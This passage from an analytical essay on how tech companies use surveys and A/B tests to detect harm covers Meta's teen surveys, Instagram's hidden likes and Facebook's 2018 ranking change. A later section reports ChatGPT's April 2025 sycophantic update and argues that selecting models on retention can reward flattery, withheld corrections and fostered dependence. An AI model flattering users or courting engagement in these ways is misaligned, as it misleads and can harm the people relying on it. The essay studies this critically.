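The survey is better known for its overall rates. In the previous week, 51.6% of respondents had experienced at least one of the five problems they were asked about, but the list also included app crashes and too many ads, so this figure does not measure serious harm. The figures for individual problems are more informative. CCDH reports that 11.9% of users had received unwanted sexual advances and 25.3% had witnessed hate. In *Written Testimony of Arturo Bejar*, given to the Senate, Bejar (2023) put the rate of unwanted advances at 13% among those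 aged 13 to 15.

Meta's usual public measure, prevalence, gives a very different impression. It is the share of all views that go to content that breaks the rules, and in 2021 it was 0.05% for hate speech on Facebook. Both figures can be correct, because a tiny share of views can still affect many users. At that rate, someone who sees 600 posts a week has about a 26% chance of seeing at least one hateful post. (This assumes that hateful posts are spread evenly, which they are not.) Prevalence also leaves out anything upsetting that the rules allow.

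A company that looked only at user reports would have little idea how many users have bad experiences. Bejar told Meta's leaders that about 51% of users had a bad experience each week, that 1% of those people reported it, and that 2% of the reports led to removal. At those rates, out of a million users, 510,000 would have a bad experience each week, 5,100 would report it, and about 100 would see the content removed.

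Bejar emailed Mark Zuckerberg and other senior leaders with the findings on 5 October 2021. He said that Sheryl Sandberg expressed sympathy for his daughter, who had received such advances, and that Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, asked for a meeting, but that Zuckerberg never replied. Two years later, Bejar said, teenagers still had no way to flag a conversation as an unwanted sexual advance. The survey showed the problem clearly, but only long after the features involved had launched, and he saw almost no action on it.

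Mosseri has since dismissed this kind of evidence, saying in a March 2025 deposition that self-reported surveys are "notoriously problematic" and that Meta does not generally share their results, as Claims Journal's *Meta Survey Found 19% of Young Teens on Instagram Report Unwanted Nude* (2026) reports. His criticism is fair when applied to exact levels. The first estimate of unwanted advances among the youngest teenagers was 24.4%, almost twice the 13% that the researchers later settled on. The researchers also asked for people's ages last, so they knew the ages of only the 67.5% who finished. Facebook similarly criticized another internal survey of teenagers because the analysts had not corrected for non-response and many of the samples were very small.

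But these problems would have to be enormous to make the finding unimportant. Even a true rate of 5% would mean that one young teenager in twenty received unwanted advances each week. The problems also matter less for the comparison with the holdout, because both groups answered the same questions under the same conditions.

### Instagram's hidden likes

Instagram's test of hidden like counts shows that a survey can detect a benefit when the usual metrics show only negative effects. In 2019, in a test called Project Daisy, the company hid the number of likes on other people's posts from a random group of users, who could still see the likes on their own. It hoped to reduce the pressure on teenagers and improve its reputation.

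Revenue fell by 1.0%, give or take 0.9 points. Likes fell by 1.2% and comments by 2.1%. By those measures, the change was a failure. The survey results were more mixed, as these average scores for younger users after seven weeks show. The scores come from leaked documents reproduced in *Case Study on Online Youth Harms* (2023), a Harvard discussion paper.

| Question about the last seven days | Likes visible | Likes hidden |
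|---|---|---|
| How often did you compare your likes with other people's? | 2.64 | 2.44 |
| How much did you care about the number of likes you got? | 2.92 | 2.80 |
| How easy was it to see which posts were popular? | 3.51 | 3.34 |
| How good did you feel when looking at your feed? | 3.52 | 3.51 |

When likes were hidden, young people compared themselves with others less and found it harder to tell what was popular. These effects were around 0.14 standard deviations, which the survey could detect with about 2,700 answers in each group. It couldn't settle whether hiding likes changed how good they felt, because it had less than a 50% chance of detecting a change of 0.05 standard deviations.

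The internal team called the launch "a judgment call" and tentatively recommended it for March 2020, partly because policymakers, journalists and academics liked the idea. A later document also discussed blocking the launch because the feature missed its commercial targets. Instagram released it in May 2021 as an option, off by default, explaining that some people had found hidden likes helpful and others annoying.

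That explanation fits the survey, but how many people benefited depended on the default. According to an internal document cited by Cunningham and colleagues, only 0.72% of people chose to hide like counts when they had to switch the setting on, while 35% left them hidden when that was the default. *Case Study on Online Youth Harms* argues that Instagram put commercial interests first. We can't tell from the public evidence whether that was the motive or whether the company was really concerned about annoying users. Either way, like counts had been visible for years by the time the setting launched. The company knew before launch that hiding them reduced social comparison, and it chose a version that almost nobody would use.

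The project also ran on Facebook, where the results were less encouraging, and Facebook dropped it. The Harvard paper describes teenagers' responses on the two platforms as comparable, but in the Facebook scores it reproduces, younger users in both groups compared their likes with other people's equally often (1.94).

### Putting survey answers into the ranking

Platforms can also use surveys to prevent bad outcomes as well as detect them, by ranking posts on users' predicted answers. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook added predicted "worth your time" answers to its ranking of political posts, and views of misinformation fell by 12%.

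This is surprising, because Cunningham writes that people often rate misinformation as "informative" and "worth my time", and that answers to most such questions closely track engagement. Perhaps the survey signal only had to be better than what it partly replaced. If false stories do well on "worth your time" but even better on comments and shares, shifting some weight to the survey will still lower their ranking. In that case, the result wouldn't show that users can recognise misinformation when asked. The result also comes from a single short test of political posts, so it can't show whether publishers would have learned to write false stories that scored well.

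Facebook also used "worth your time" as an outcome. In a 2022 analysis, it predicted which posts people would dismiss with the small X in the corner and used the prediction in ranking. "Worth your time" scores rose by 3.3%, and the prevalence of "viral inflammatory content" fell by 8–10%. Using the survey this way is a more convincing check, because the company measured a different signal from the one it optimised.

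Platforms have a stronger incentive to use surveys if doing so improves retention. Several platforms at the workshop had a model that predicted survey answers about individual items, and its predictions correlated with long-term retention, but Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence that using such a model in ranking helped. *Retentive Relevance* (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) has since provided some evidence from Meta. Its survey asks people whether they would come back to the platform for more posts like the one they saw, rather than whether they enjoyed it. The answers predicted next-day retention better than engagement signals or other survey questions did, especially for users with little history. In a 14-day A/B test, using a model of those answers in the last stage of ranking improved engagement, retention and content quality.

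The result is promising for new users, about whom clicks reveal little. But returning the next day is very different from returning next year. The question is also closer to the company's goal than to the user's. Someone who intends to come back for more of the kind of videos they wish they watched less would have to answer yes. A company that relied on this survey alone would have a better forecast of retention but no independent check on whether people were better off.

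### Re-ranking feeds from outside

Almost all of this evidence comes from the platforms or from leaks. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, ran an experiment without a platform's help. They recruited people to install a browser extension that re-ordered, removed or added posts in their Facebook, X and Reddit feeds before the posts appeared on the screen. For up to six months around the 2024 US presidential election, 9,386 people saw either their normal feeds or one of five alternatives. Two alternatives moved constructive posts up, and one of those also moved toxic posts down. Two others replaced political posts, one with posts that defied party stereotypes and the other with posts likely to appeal to both sides. The fifth added news from credible sources.

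The researchers collected 16,823 survey responses at sign-up, but only 5,700 just before the election and 3,739 just before the inauguration. They found no significant difference between the groups in who dropped out, which supports comparing them, though the people who stayed may not be typical. A simple comparison of the 3,739 final answers would reliably detect only effects of about 0.10 standard deviations or more, but the researchers could look for smaller ones because they had each person's earlier answers.

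On average, the alternative feeds reduced hostility between supporters of the two parties by 0.027 standard deviations and lowered an index of the quality of people's experiences on social media by 0.038. They had no detectable effect on well-being. The evidence is stronger for the drop in the experience index (p < 0.01) than for the drop in hostility, which was significant only at the 5% level. Even if the feeds had no effect, there would be a 40% chance of at least one of the ten main outcomes reaching that level, assuming the outcomes were independent.

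Time spent would have been a poor guide to these effects. People used Facebook for 0.37 fewer minutes a day and Reddit for 0.2 fewer, but X for 0.32 more. An analyst at X who saw only that increase might have launched the new feeds as an improvement, even though participants' overall experience of social media had become slightly worse. The decline came mainly from the added news and the posts that contradicted stereotypes, which changed the experience index by −0.068 and −0.064. Stray and colleagues suggest that bad news and uncomfortable opinions may be unpleasant to read, or that the new posts displaced ones people valued. The version that moved toxic posts down had no significant effect on the experience index and reduced hostility by 0.042.

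These estimates may understate the effects of a platform making the same changes for everyone. The extension worked only on desktop, so participants still had their normal feeds on their phones, where most people do most of their scrolling. It also could not change what their friends saw or what people had reason to post.

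## Harms that experiments on individual users do not register

Platforms' own experiments also don't change what people have an incentive to post. If Facebook tries a new ranking formula on 1% of its users, publishers won't change what they write, because almost all their readers still see posts ranked by the old formula. Publishers may well change what they write once the new formula applies to everyone.

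Suppose a new ranking formula gives divisive posts 50% more views. During a test on 1% of users, a publisher's divisive posts gain about 0.5% in total views, too little for the publisher to notice. After launch they gain 50%, and the publisher starts writing more of them. Users' feeds then become more divisive than they were in the test, because there are more such posts to show. Advertisers and video creators also adjust to what a platform rewards, and a small test gives them just as little reason to change what they do.

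A holdout group doesn't reveal this effect either, because its members see posts by the same publishers. For example, 70% of users might be satisfied before the launch. The publishers' new posts then lower this to 67% in the holdout group, which still has the old formula, and to 68% among everyone else, because the new formula offsets some of the drop. The company would compare 68% with 67% and conclude that the launch had helped, although users were more satisfied before it. Statisticians call it interference when a treatment also affects the control group.

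### Facebook's 2018 ranking change

In 2017, people were commenting, liking and resharing less on Facebook, and ordinary users had been writing fewer original posts for years. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) reports, based on leaked documents, that the company feared people would eventually leave. In January 2018, Facebook announced that its News Feed would favour "meaningful social interactions" (MSI) between friends and family. Zuckerberg expected people to spend less time on Facebook as a result, but presented the change as good for their well-being.

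Facebook built the new metric in just over a month. According to Metz's *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, the company asked more than 69,000 people in five countries which kinds of feedback they found meaningful. The resulting scale gave 1 point for a like, 5 for an emoji reaction or a reshare without text, and 30 for a "significant" comment. Facebook multiplied the score by 0.3 if the two people were strangers. A comment counted as significant if it had at least five distinct tokens (words or parts of words), so a hostile comment could score as highly as a friendly one.

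A Facebook spokeswoman told Metz that the company had tested the scale three times on a subset of users before launch. Those tests gave publishers little reason to react, but the public announcement gave them one. Nieman Lab (2018) quotes Mosseri, who then ran News Feed, warning publishers that their reach might fall as Facebook made room for friends' posts and "updates that spark conversation". In the first half of 2018, BuzzFeed's traffic fell by 13% and Breitbart's by 46%. Publishers therefore had a reason to change what they posted and a fair idea of what would win back their audience.

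The launch was a success by Facebook's usual measures. In 2018, an internal note described MSI as "beneficial for most metrics", including revenue and the number of daily users. Accounts conflict on time spent. Metz reports that people spent more time looking at their News Feeds, while Hagey and Horwitz report that time on the platform fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted.

Facebook's comparisons with holdout groups also showed no sign of harm. Cunningham and colleagues cite a leaked document reporting that the new ranking raised the number of people who gave the highest satisfaction rating by 0.5%. If this is a relative increase and a fifth of users gave the top rating, it amounts to only 0.1 percentage points. The survey of 100,000 people that found no difference in general well-being used a six-month holdout. If half of them were in the holdout, the survey could reliably detect a difference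 of about 0.018 standard deviations, so the ranking's direct effect on well-being was probably tiny in either direction.

Yet when Facebook's data scientists repeatedly surveyed users that summer, many thought the quality of their feeds had declined. Both results can be right, because if publishers' new posts had made everyone's feed worse, satisfaction would have fallen in the holdout too, and the new formula could still have come out slightly ahead. But a trend over time has no control group, so the decline could also have been unrelated to the ranking.

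Publishers provided more direct evidence. In autumn 2018, BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, complained to Facebook that the new ranking rewarded divisive posts. A BuzzFeed list of things that "almost all white people" are guilty of saying had attracted 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of them attacking the article or arguing about race, while BuzzFeed's news videos and self-care articles were struggling. Peretti had a commercial interest in blaming the algorithm, but a Facebook researcher then found in the data that links to BuzzFeed got more clicks when the posts containing them had more negative comments. The researcher also examined 13 other publishers and sites and found that the pattern extended well beyond BuzzFeed.

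Political parties described the same incentive. In April 2019, Facebook researchers reported that one Polish party's social media team had, by its own estimate, increased its share of negative posts from 50% to 80% because of the new ranking. Spanish parties told the researchers that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement.

Outside data support only part of this account. The analytics firm Sotrender studied the official pages of Poland's main parties for a Washington Post article republished by Stars and Stripes (2021). Both positive and negative posts did well before 2018, but afterwards negative ones were more likely to spread widely. However, the opposition party Civic Platform had already turned more negative in 2015, and the governing Law and Justice party became more positive after the 2018 change. Sotrender's founder pointed out that much of the parties' fighting took place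 away from their official pages.

Researchers compared local US party pages on Facebook and Twitter. Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say* reports that engagement with Republican pages rose sharply on Facebook by autumn 2018 but not on Twitter. If Republicans had simply become more enthusiastic, engagement should have risen on both. The researchers thought the ranking change might be the cause but couldn't confirm it without seeing the algorithm.

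Facebook rejected the wider criticism. In *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong*, Clegg (2021) accused the newspaper of cherry-picking quotations and denied that the company ignored inconvenient research, but he didn't discuss the 2018 change. A spokesperson quoted in Fox Business' *Facebook defends 2018 algorithm changes, blames 'partisan divisions' on history* defended the change, arguing that engagement with friends and family is better for well-being than the alternative and that partisan divisions were growing long before Facebook existed. This is a reasonable answer to the claim that Facebook is the main cause of political division, but the company's own researchers had made the narrower claim that the ranking rewarded publishers and parties for divisive posts.

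Facebook noticed the problem within about a year of launch but acted on it slowly. In spring 2020, it stopped using predicted comments and shares from people further down a chain of reshares to favour civic and health posts. Zuckerberg would not extend the change to all posts if it significantly reduced meaningful social interactions (MSI). By October 2020, Facebook had also cut the weight of an angry reaction from 5 points to zero.

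### Randomising markets or creators

To measure how publishers respond, a company has to change the ranking for enough of their readers that they notice. It can do this by randomly assigning whole cities or countries instead of individual users, but people in the same place tend to resemble one another, so each additional person adds less information. The number of independent users that would give the same precision is

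N / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

where N is the total number of users, m is the number in each market, and ρ measures how similar people in the same market are. With a million users in 100 cities and a ρ of only 0.01, the experiment is as informative as an ordinary test on about 9,900 people.

Cities may also be too small a unit to randomise. A national newspaper won't rewrite its headlines for readers in Kraków, so the company would have to randomise countries, which are few and differ greatly. By September 2018, Facebook was using a different mix of MSI and video in 11 countries. If it had picked them at random, it could have checked whether publishers there posted fewer divisive articles. But it apparently picked them because MSI was performing poorly there, so any difference in what publishers posted might have had another cause.

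*Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues, 2025) suggests recruiting connected chunks of a social network. This keeps most of a person's friends in the same group, so it works well for studying how friends influence each other. It is less useful for studying publishers, whose readers are spread across many chunks.

A company can instead randomise publishers, applying the new ranking to posts by half of them, for every reader, and checking whether those publishers change what they write. But publishers compete for the same space. If the ranking gives the treated half 10% more views and the control half 10% fewer, the treated half ends up about 22% ahead, even though launching the change for everyone would leave average views the same. Publishers also need months to notice and adapt, and during that time the experiment affects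 every user's feed.

Facebook did have some evidence of this kind before the 2018 launch. It had run experiments that gave some posts slightly more likes or comments, and used them to predict how many more original posts people would write in return. These predictions were about the number of posts, whereas the later complaints were about their tone. Some of the clearest warnings came from Peretti's email and from interviews with political parties. Interviews can't establish the size of an effect, but they are much cheaper than randomising countries, and a company could do some before launch.

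### Rare harms

A test can also miss a harm simply because few people suffer it. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from rate p₁ to rate p₂, in a two-sided test at 5% significance, each group needs about

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

users. The table applies this to events that become 50% more common.

| Rate without the change | Rate with the change | Users needed per group |
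|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.5 in 1,000 | 78,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.5 in 10,000 | 784,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.5 in 100,000 | 7.8 million |
| 1 in a million | 1.5 in a million | 78 million |

Suppose a change increases the rate of a harmful event from 1 to 1.5 users in 10,000. With 50,000 users per group, a company would expect 5 cases in the control group and 7.5 in the treatment group, and would detect the increase only about one time in ten. If it then launched the change to 100 million people, 5,000 more of them would be harmed. This calculation assumes that the company can count the cases, but many of the most serious events, such as a suicide attempt or a fraud completed over the phone, don't appear in its logs.

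Companies can instead measure something more common that tends to come before the harm, such as heavy exposure to a certain kind of video. Cunningham and colleagues cite a change to YouTube's recommendations meant to reduce the "unhealthy" content seen by the 5% of users most exposed to it, rather than by the average user. This is a sensible target, but it uses exposure as a surrogate for the harm. If a change made the videos more extreme but not more numerous, exposure would stay the same while the harm increased.

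### Harm to particular groups

An average can hide a more common harm. In Microsoft's test of Word, a success metric rose although engagement fell among people who only read documents. The same happened with Facebook's 2018 ranking. Daily use rose overall, but in April 2018, after the launch, the company found that MSI was reducing the number of daily users of its Android app in India. Its analysts thought it could recover the loss by relying less on MSI and recommending more video. Ethan Zuckerman, a media researcher interviewed by Metz, offers a reason why one formula might not suit every country. He said people in Myanmar used Facebook more as a news service than to keep up with friends.

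Several platforms at the workshop described by Cunningham and colleagues frequently saw large differences in effects between countries, age groups, and heavy and light users. Others thought that most ranking changes had similar proportional effects on everyone. Even when the proportional effects are similar, a change that increases exposure to a harmful kind of post will cause the largest absolute increase among the people who already see the most of it.

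The obvious remedy is to give each important group its own guardrail, but this takes far more users. In the earlier sessions example, a 1% margin required 178,000 users in each arm of the test. Applying the same margin to a group that makes up a tenth of users requires 1.78 million in each arm, or about 4 million if a company has ten such groups and wants to keep an 80% chance of approving a harmless change. Large platforms have enough users to do this for a few groups, but most companies would have to accept wider margins for the people they are trying to protect.

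A company also has to know which groups to check. Diet videos may be harmless to most people but dangerous to someone with an eating disorder, and the company usually has no record of who has one. It could try to infer this from what people watch, but the safety test would then require creating sensitive health data about its users.

### People outside the sample

Short tests over-represent heavy users, a problem experimenters call activity bias. If someone opens an app on a given day with probability q, independently of other days, the chance that they appear in a seven-day test is 1 − (1 − q)⁷. For someone who uses the app about once a month, this chance is 21%.

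Suppose that half of an app's users open it every day and half about once a month. In a seven-day test, the monthly users make up only 17% of the sample. If a redesign raises the chance of still using the app next year by 1 percentage point among daily users and lowers it by 3 points among monthly users, the test will show an average gain of 0.3 points, even though the average across all users is a loss of 1 point.

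Analysts can correct for this by giving more weight to the monthly users who did appear. They can't do so for people who didn't open the app at all, who may be the closest to leaving. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that the true long-term effect can't be recovered in such cases without further assumptions. Extending the test to 14 days raises a monthly user's chance of appearing to 38%, which still leaves out most of them.

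The user base also changes after the test, which Sigerson and colleagues call population drift. An app that grows quickly may have millions of users next year who live in different countries or own cheaper phones, and today's test contains few people like them. Unlike a two-week test, a long-running experiment that keeps enrolling newcomers, as Pandora's did, will pick up some of this change.

A product can also harm people who do not use it. A Polish voter who has never opened Facebook still lives under a government whose parties campaign there. The local news site Topix lost 53% of its traffic in the six months after Facebook changed its ranking, and its owners sold it in 2019. An experiment on users could not have included the voter or the site in its treatment or control group, however long it ran.

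### What null results show about society

Academics working with Meta ran several large experiments around the 2020 US election. According to Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, Meta recruited consenting adults through invitations at the top of their Facebook and Instagram feeds. In one experiment, the researchers expected a chronological feed to make people less polarised. Cunningham and colleagues put the effect of ranking on broad attitudes at less than 0.05 standard deviations, and these studies are the main public evidence for that figure.

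Some people concluded from the results that the platforms do not have moderate or large effects on polarisation. Bak-Coleman and colleagues think this confuses the effect on an individual with the effect on a society. Their main example is an experiment in which Facebook showed users a message that let them announce they had voted and see how many others had. The message produced about 60,000 additional votes directly and another 280,000 through its influence on users' friends.

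They also object to measuring a platform's effect by briefly removing part of it. If someone who has studied Spanish on Duolingo for years stops for a week, their Spanish will hardly get worse, but this doesn't mean the app taught them nothing. Similarly, attitudes formed over ten years on Facebook may not change back after three months with a different feed.

There are good replies to these arguments. Bak-Coleman and colleagues acknowledge that interactions between people can also dampen or reverse an effect, so a small individual effect does not necessarily hide a large social one. Their voting example was a randomised experiment that measured the influence on friends because the researchers looked for it. Thorburn, Stray and Bengani (2024) argue in *Experiments are the Best Kind of Transparency* that the alternatives to experiments on real platforms are less reliable. Statistical studies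 of existing data depend on imperfect corrections for differences between users, and people may not behave normally on a mock platform. They warn that without good causal evidence, governments may restrict speech and gain nothing from it.

The null results are good evidence that a few months with a different feed does little to change most people's politics. This counts against the simplest theory of how Facebook divides people, that its ranking makes each reader angrier. The results are much weaker evidence about what happens when everyone's feed changes and parties rewrite their posts to suit it, because no participant experienced that. Showing that such an effect exists would take evidence from whole countries or platforms, and so far that evidence is mixed, as the Polish data show.

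### Outcomes that nobody measures

All these designs require someone to choose an outcome and record it. Facebook's survey before the 2018 launch asked people what feedback they liked to give and receive. Jenna Burrell, a researcher at the nonprofit Data & Society, told Metz that the survey apparently didn't ask about the content of the posts and comments. A larger survey with the same questions would not have revealed that people were having more arguments. By December 2019, according to CBS News, a Facebook researcher was writing that much of what generated engagement left users "divided and depressed".

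Some outcomes are hard to measure even after someone has thought of them. In a May 2018 presentation that Gizmodo published, a Facebook employee argued that ranking had changed what friendship on the site meant. In this account, accepting a friend request from someone you barely know has almost no downside, because the algorithm hides dull posts. People end up with hundreds of such friends, become less willing to share anything personal, and give bad content more routes to spread. Other employees disagreed, and an ordinary A/B test could not have settled the question, because people in the control group would already have had years of friendships formed under ranking, and their friends would still have had ranked feeds.

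A company may also have reasons not to study its effects on society. Thorburn and colleagues favour making platforms release their experimental results, but warn that this could discourage companies from doing such studies. They therefore want outside researchers to be able to start experiments on the platforms, with ethics review and participants' consent. These researchers could then measure outcomes that a company would rather not measure. In the United States, however, a law that forced a platform to reorder people's feeds, even for a temporary experiment, might violate the First Amendment.

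## When a warning conflicts with an engagement metric

A company that measures the right outcome still has to decide what to do when that outcome gets worse while engagement improves. The decision depends on who sees the evidence, who can block a launch, and whose judgement prevails in a disagreement. Companies rarely describe such decisions in public, but OpenAI did after it withdrew an update to ChatGPT.

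### The April 2025 GPT-4o update

In spring 2025, GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which reward signals rate a model's responses and training makes highly rated kinds of response more likely. For the April update to GPT-4o, OpenAI added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings are often useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but people also tend to reward responses that agree with them.

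The update included several other changes, such as better use of memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement).

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, describes how OpenAI chose which version of ChatGPT to launch. Engineers created many candidates with slightly different training recipes and kept the handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety. Four employees said that users in A/B tests preferred the responses of one candidate, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. The share of people who returned each day or week had by then become an important measure for the ChatGPT product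 team.

The A/B test was a poor check on flattery because OpenAI's metrics for such tests include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data it had just used in training. If a model has learned to win approval by flattering people, the flattery will count as an improvement in a test that measures approval. Facebook had avoided this problem by ranking posts on predicted dismissals but judging the result by "worth your time" answers.

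OpenAI also asks experienced staff to talk to each new model before launch, which it calls a "vibe check". Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought HH felt off because it was too eager to prolong conversations and praised users extravagantly. According to three employees, the team set up a Slack channel to discuss its sycophancy. OpenAI's account is milder. It says that some testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but that hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy and some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Staff had doubts before the launch in both accounts, but the difference matters because overruling vague unease is easier to excuse than overruling a specific warning.

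The testers had no failed test to support them. OpenAI's guidelines for its models discouraged sycophancy, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance. But none of its pre-launch tests measured sycophancy, although Anthropic, a rival developer, had created a test for it in 2022. The safety tests that could block an OpenAI launch dealt mostly with malicious users, and the company used its tests of hallucination and deception more to track progress than to stop releases. Managers therefore had to weigh good numbers against a few people's impressions, and chose to launch.

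OpenAI began releasing HH on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users immediately complained about the flattery. By Sunday, the company had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended, and that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began a full rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

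This was much faster than Facebook's response to complaints about its 2018 ranking change, but the problem was also unusually easy to see. When one user mockingly proposed a café for soggy cereal, the chatbot replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI went back to GG, the version from late March, which it described as more balanced. But GG had a less obvious version of the same fault, which had gone unnoticed. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, and these included GG. The company kept GG because it did not want to lose that version's gains in maths, science and coding. It did not release a less validating default model, GPT-5, until August.

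Staff noticed the problem with HH before launch but managers overruled them, whereas OpenAI recognised the problem with GG only after launch. In March, Altman and other leaders had received puzzling emails from people who believed ChatGPT understood them as nobody else could, but the company was not yet searching conversations for signs of psychological distress. HH was live for only a few days, so it is unlikely to explain most of the nearly 50 mental health crises during ChatGPT conversations that the Times found. We also can't tell from those cases how often the chatbot caused the crisis.

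### What OpenAI changed

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour, including its personality, as reasons to block a launch. It would act on imperfect measurements or testers' impressions, even when A/B results looked good. It also began adding sycophancy tests to its launch process and planned to let volunteers try some models early.

These changes give a doubtful tester more influence, though OpenAI did not specify who would make the final decision or how serious a doubt had to be. The new tests also need a fixed standard, because if OpenAI had only checked whether HH was more sycophantic than GG, it could have rejected HH without learning that GG was also too sycophantic. None of the announced changes would measure how users were doing weeks or months after a launch.

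The pressure to raise engagement also continued. Some users found GPT-5 cold and felt that they had lost a friend. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal of 5% more daily active users by the end of the year. A tester who wanted to delay a popular model would therefore have been arguing against an urgent company-wide target, although this doesn't show that OpenAI relaxed its new checks.

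### A four-week trial of ChatGPT

OpenAI had already helped to run the kind of study that could measure longer-term effects on users. OpenAI and MIT Media Lab's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional wellbeing in ChatGPT* summarises a randomised trial that, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, took place in autumn 2024. The researchers registered their plan in advance and recruited 981 people to use ChatGPT daily for about four weeks. They compared text, a neutral voice and a more engaging voice, and asked participants about loneliness, contact with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

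The more engaging voice did not lead to worse outcomes than the neutral voice or text. This is reassuring only about large effects. With about 327 people per mode, a simple comparison of two modes would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.22 standard deviations.

People who used ChatGPT most had the worst outcomes on average. The researchers did not randomise how much people used it, so they couldn't tell whether heavy use made people lonelier or lonely people used it more. Either explanation is a reason to be careful about using daily returns as a success metric. If heavy use is harmful, an increase in returns may be part of the harm. If lonely people use it more, a model that encourages people to return may have its strongest effect on those already struggling.

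In other results, personal conversations went with more loneliness but less emotional dependence at moderate levels of use. Non-personal conversations tended to increase dependence, especially among heavy users. So emotional conversations were not clearly the more harmful kind. A company that used a single measure, such as loneliness, would have missed this pattern.

In a parallel study, OpenAI used software to analyse nearly 40 million ChatGPT interactions without anyone reading them. The vast majority showed no signs of emotional engagement, which was concentrated in a small group of users. The researchers warned that platform-wide averages might therefore hide any effect on that group.

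A trial of this size can't detect the rarest harms. After GPT-5's release, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in their conversations, which is less than one person in a group of 981. Unlike a social media company trying to learn whether a feed has upset someone, a chatbot company may have the evidence in its own logs. An A/B test would need about 112,000 users per group to detect a 50% increase from 0.07%, by the sample-size formula used earlier for rare harms. Two such groups would be about 0.03% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users at the time. Errors by the software that identifies these conversations would raise the number needed, but OpenAI could still run this test before every major update.

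OpenAI could probably fit a four-week survey between updates too, since it released five major GPT-4o updates in less than a year, or roughly one every ten weeks. Surveying several thousand people about each one would delay launches, but much less than a year-long holdout would.

### Whether A/B testing selects for retention

Some people see the GPT-4o update as an example of a more general problem. A single A/B test only measures the effect of a change, but a company that keeps running tests and launching the winners is also selecting which versions of its product to keep. If it picks winners by retention, it will keep the versions that bring people back. This can happen even if nobody intends to make the product hard to leave.

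A chatbot can raise retention by giving better answers. It can also raise retention by not correcting users' mistakes, ending a complete answer with another question, hiding its uncertainty so that people don't try a competitor, or encouraging them to treat it as a friend. Better answers are difficult to produce, so some of these other methods may be easier.

Suppose a company picks the best of five candidates on retention. If the candidates' retention follows a bell curve and the company measures it accurately, the winner will on average be 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. If retention and flattery have a correlation of 0.3 across candidates, the winner's flattery will on average be about 0.35 standard deviations above the mean (1.16 × 0.3). After five rounds, each starting from the last winner, flattery will have risen by about 1.7 standard deviations, though a tester would find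 it hard to notice the increase in any one round.

The first of several good objections to this argument is that selection by A/B test uses little information. Each test produces one decision about a whole model, whereas training on users' ratings can adjust the model based on a huge number of individual responses. In the GPT-4o case, training seems to have produced most of the flattery, and the A/B test then failed to reject it. The case is good evidence that a sycophantic model can pass an A/B test, but weak evidence that A/B testing alone would create one.

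People also return to products because they find them useful. OpenAI's spokesperson, Hannah Wong, told the Times that the company looks at whether users return "because that shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to". This must be true of many users, who would leave if the chatbot kept giving them wrong answers. OpenAI also screened its candidates for intelligence and safety before comparing their retention. Such screening limits how badly a product can do on the qualities the company measures.

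The complaints about HH suggest that users may also dislike being manipulated. But the Times describes the complainers as OpenAI's most vocal users, while a random sample of users had preferred HH and come back to it more often. OpenAI withdrew the model before running a longer test, which might have shown that people tired of the flattery or that they came to rely on it.

The argument seems right about the direction of the pressure whenever a harmful trait raises retention and nobody measures the trait. The developers could find out how strong the pressure is by running a sycophancy test on every candidate from their past A/B tests and checking whether the winners flattered users more than the losers did.

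### Facebook's "bad for the world" test

Good engagement numbers helped a harmful change to GPT-4o launch, and poor ones can stop a change that would reduce harm. In November 2020, The New York Times reported that Facebook had surveyed users about whether particular posts were "good for the world" or "bad for the world". The most widely seen posts were more likely to be rated "bad for the world". Facebook trained a model to predict these answers and tried moving the worst posts down people's feeds. Users saw less objectionable content but opened Facebook less often.

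The team then tried a version that demoted these posts less strongly. It left more of them in people's feeds but did not reduce the number of sessions, and Facebook launched it.

Bing's experimenters trusted sessions per user as a sign of satisfaction, but at Facebook the same kind of metric was an obstacle to a change meant to improve what people saw. People open a search engine when they have something to find, so frequent visits are a fairly good sign that it works. But they may open a social network to follow an argument they wish they had never seen. Fewer sessions could mean that the feed had become dull or less compulsive, and experimenters can't tell which from the count alone.

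The loss in sessions may not have lasted either, since the early effect in Facebook's minimal integrity holdout later reversed. Keeping the stronger demotion for a small random group could have shown whether their sessions recovered.

Facebook had some reasons to be cautious, since surveys of this kind have the weaknesses described earlier and people may call a post bad for the world because they disagree with it. Those are reasons to test the predictions more carefully, but not to choose the strength of demotion that leaves sessions unchanged.

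### Instagram's break reminder

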